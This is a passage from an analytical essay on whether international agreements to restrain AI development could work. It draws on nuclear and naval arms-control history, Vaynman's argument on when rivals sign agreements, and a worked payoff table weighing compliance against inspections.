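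The NPT fits this model only partly. Some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as trading technology for restraint, and Washington also shared nuclear technology with countries that had not joined. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help became more likely to seek a bomb, though one of them also found that joining the NPT made seeking a bomb less likely. AI knowledge may be even harder than nuclear knowledge to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

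The deal would also leave the leader free to keep developing AI. It could reduce the number of states in a race, but it would not produce the mutual pause that most supporters of restraint want. China would have to accept the United States reaching transformative AI first, in return for a steady supply of older technology. Chinese commentators who suspect that a freeze would keep their country in second place would probably like this deal even less.

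### When rivals sign at all

A state may refuse for decades to join an agreement that cannot work without it. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign when political upheaval in one makes the others less sure what it will do.

A small calculation shows how doubt can help. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 without inspections but only 5 with them, because inspections give it time to respond. The inspections themselves reduce its payoff by 2.

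| Chance that the rival will comply | Value without inspections | Value with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 6.5 |
| 70% | 1 | 3.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | −17 | −5.5 |

A state that is 90 percent sure its rival will comply can rely on an informal understanding. If its confidence falls to 70 percent, it does better with a formal agreement and some monitoring, a choice Vaynman calls hedging. A state that thinks its rival is only 10 percent likely to comply will sign nothing. If that chance rises to 50 percent, an agreement becomes worth the gamble, but only with strong inspections, a choice Vaynman calls risking.

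Vaynman opens with the INF Treaty as an example of doubts that helped two rivals agree. In September 1987, American officials argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles at home, including the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed the treaty that December.

If Vaynman is right, an agreement on AI might become possible after a change of government or a political crisis, even if relations were still bad. American policy has been unpredictable enough to create doubt in Beijing. The Qiushi essay may have created some doubt in Washington. However, Vaynman's argument concerns political upheaval, and China has had the same leader since 2012.

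### How far the comparison goes

The naval and superpower treaties are few, and they are not independent cases, because the same two rivals negotiated SALT I, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Each time a missing near-peer seemed to weaken an agreement, something else could also have weakened it. Japan was conquering parts of China in the 1930s, Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and the war in Ukraine overshadowed the end of New START. Verdier's test covers far more countries, but it mostly concerns states deciding whether to obtain a weapon the superpowers already had.

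Earlier weapons were also much easier to count. The Washington treaty lists by name the 70 capital ships that its members could keep for the time being. No treaty could list AI capabilities this way, because they depend on algorithms as well as chips. An outsider could also steal a model, which was not a risk with battle fleets. The members of an AI agreement might therefore have to worry about states that look weak today.

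Stafford and Trager expect an extra advance in AI to keep its value for longer than an extra warhead does, which may also make outsiders harder to tolerate. But AI is easier to control than battleships were in one respect, because nearly all advanced AI processors now come from TSMC, whereas several countries could build a battleship in 1922. As long as that remains true, members could control what outsiders can buy and so keep many of them, though probably not China, from becoming near-peers.
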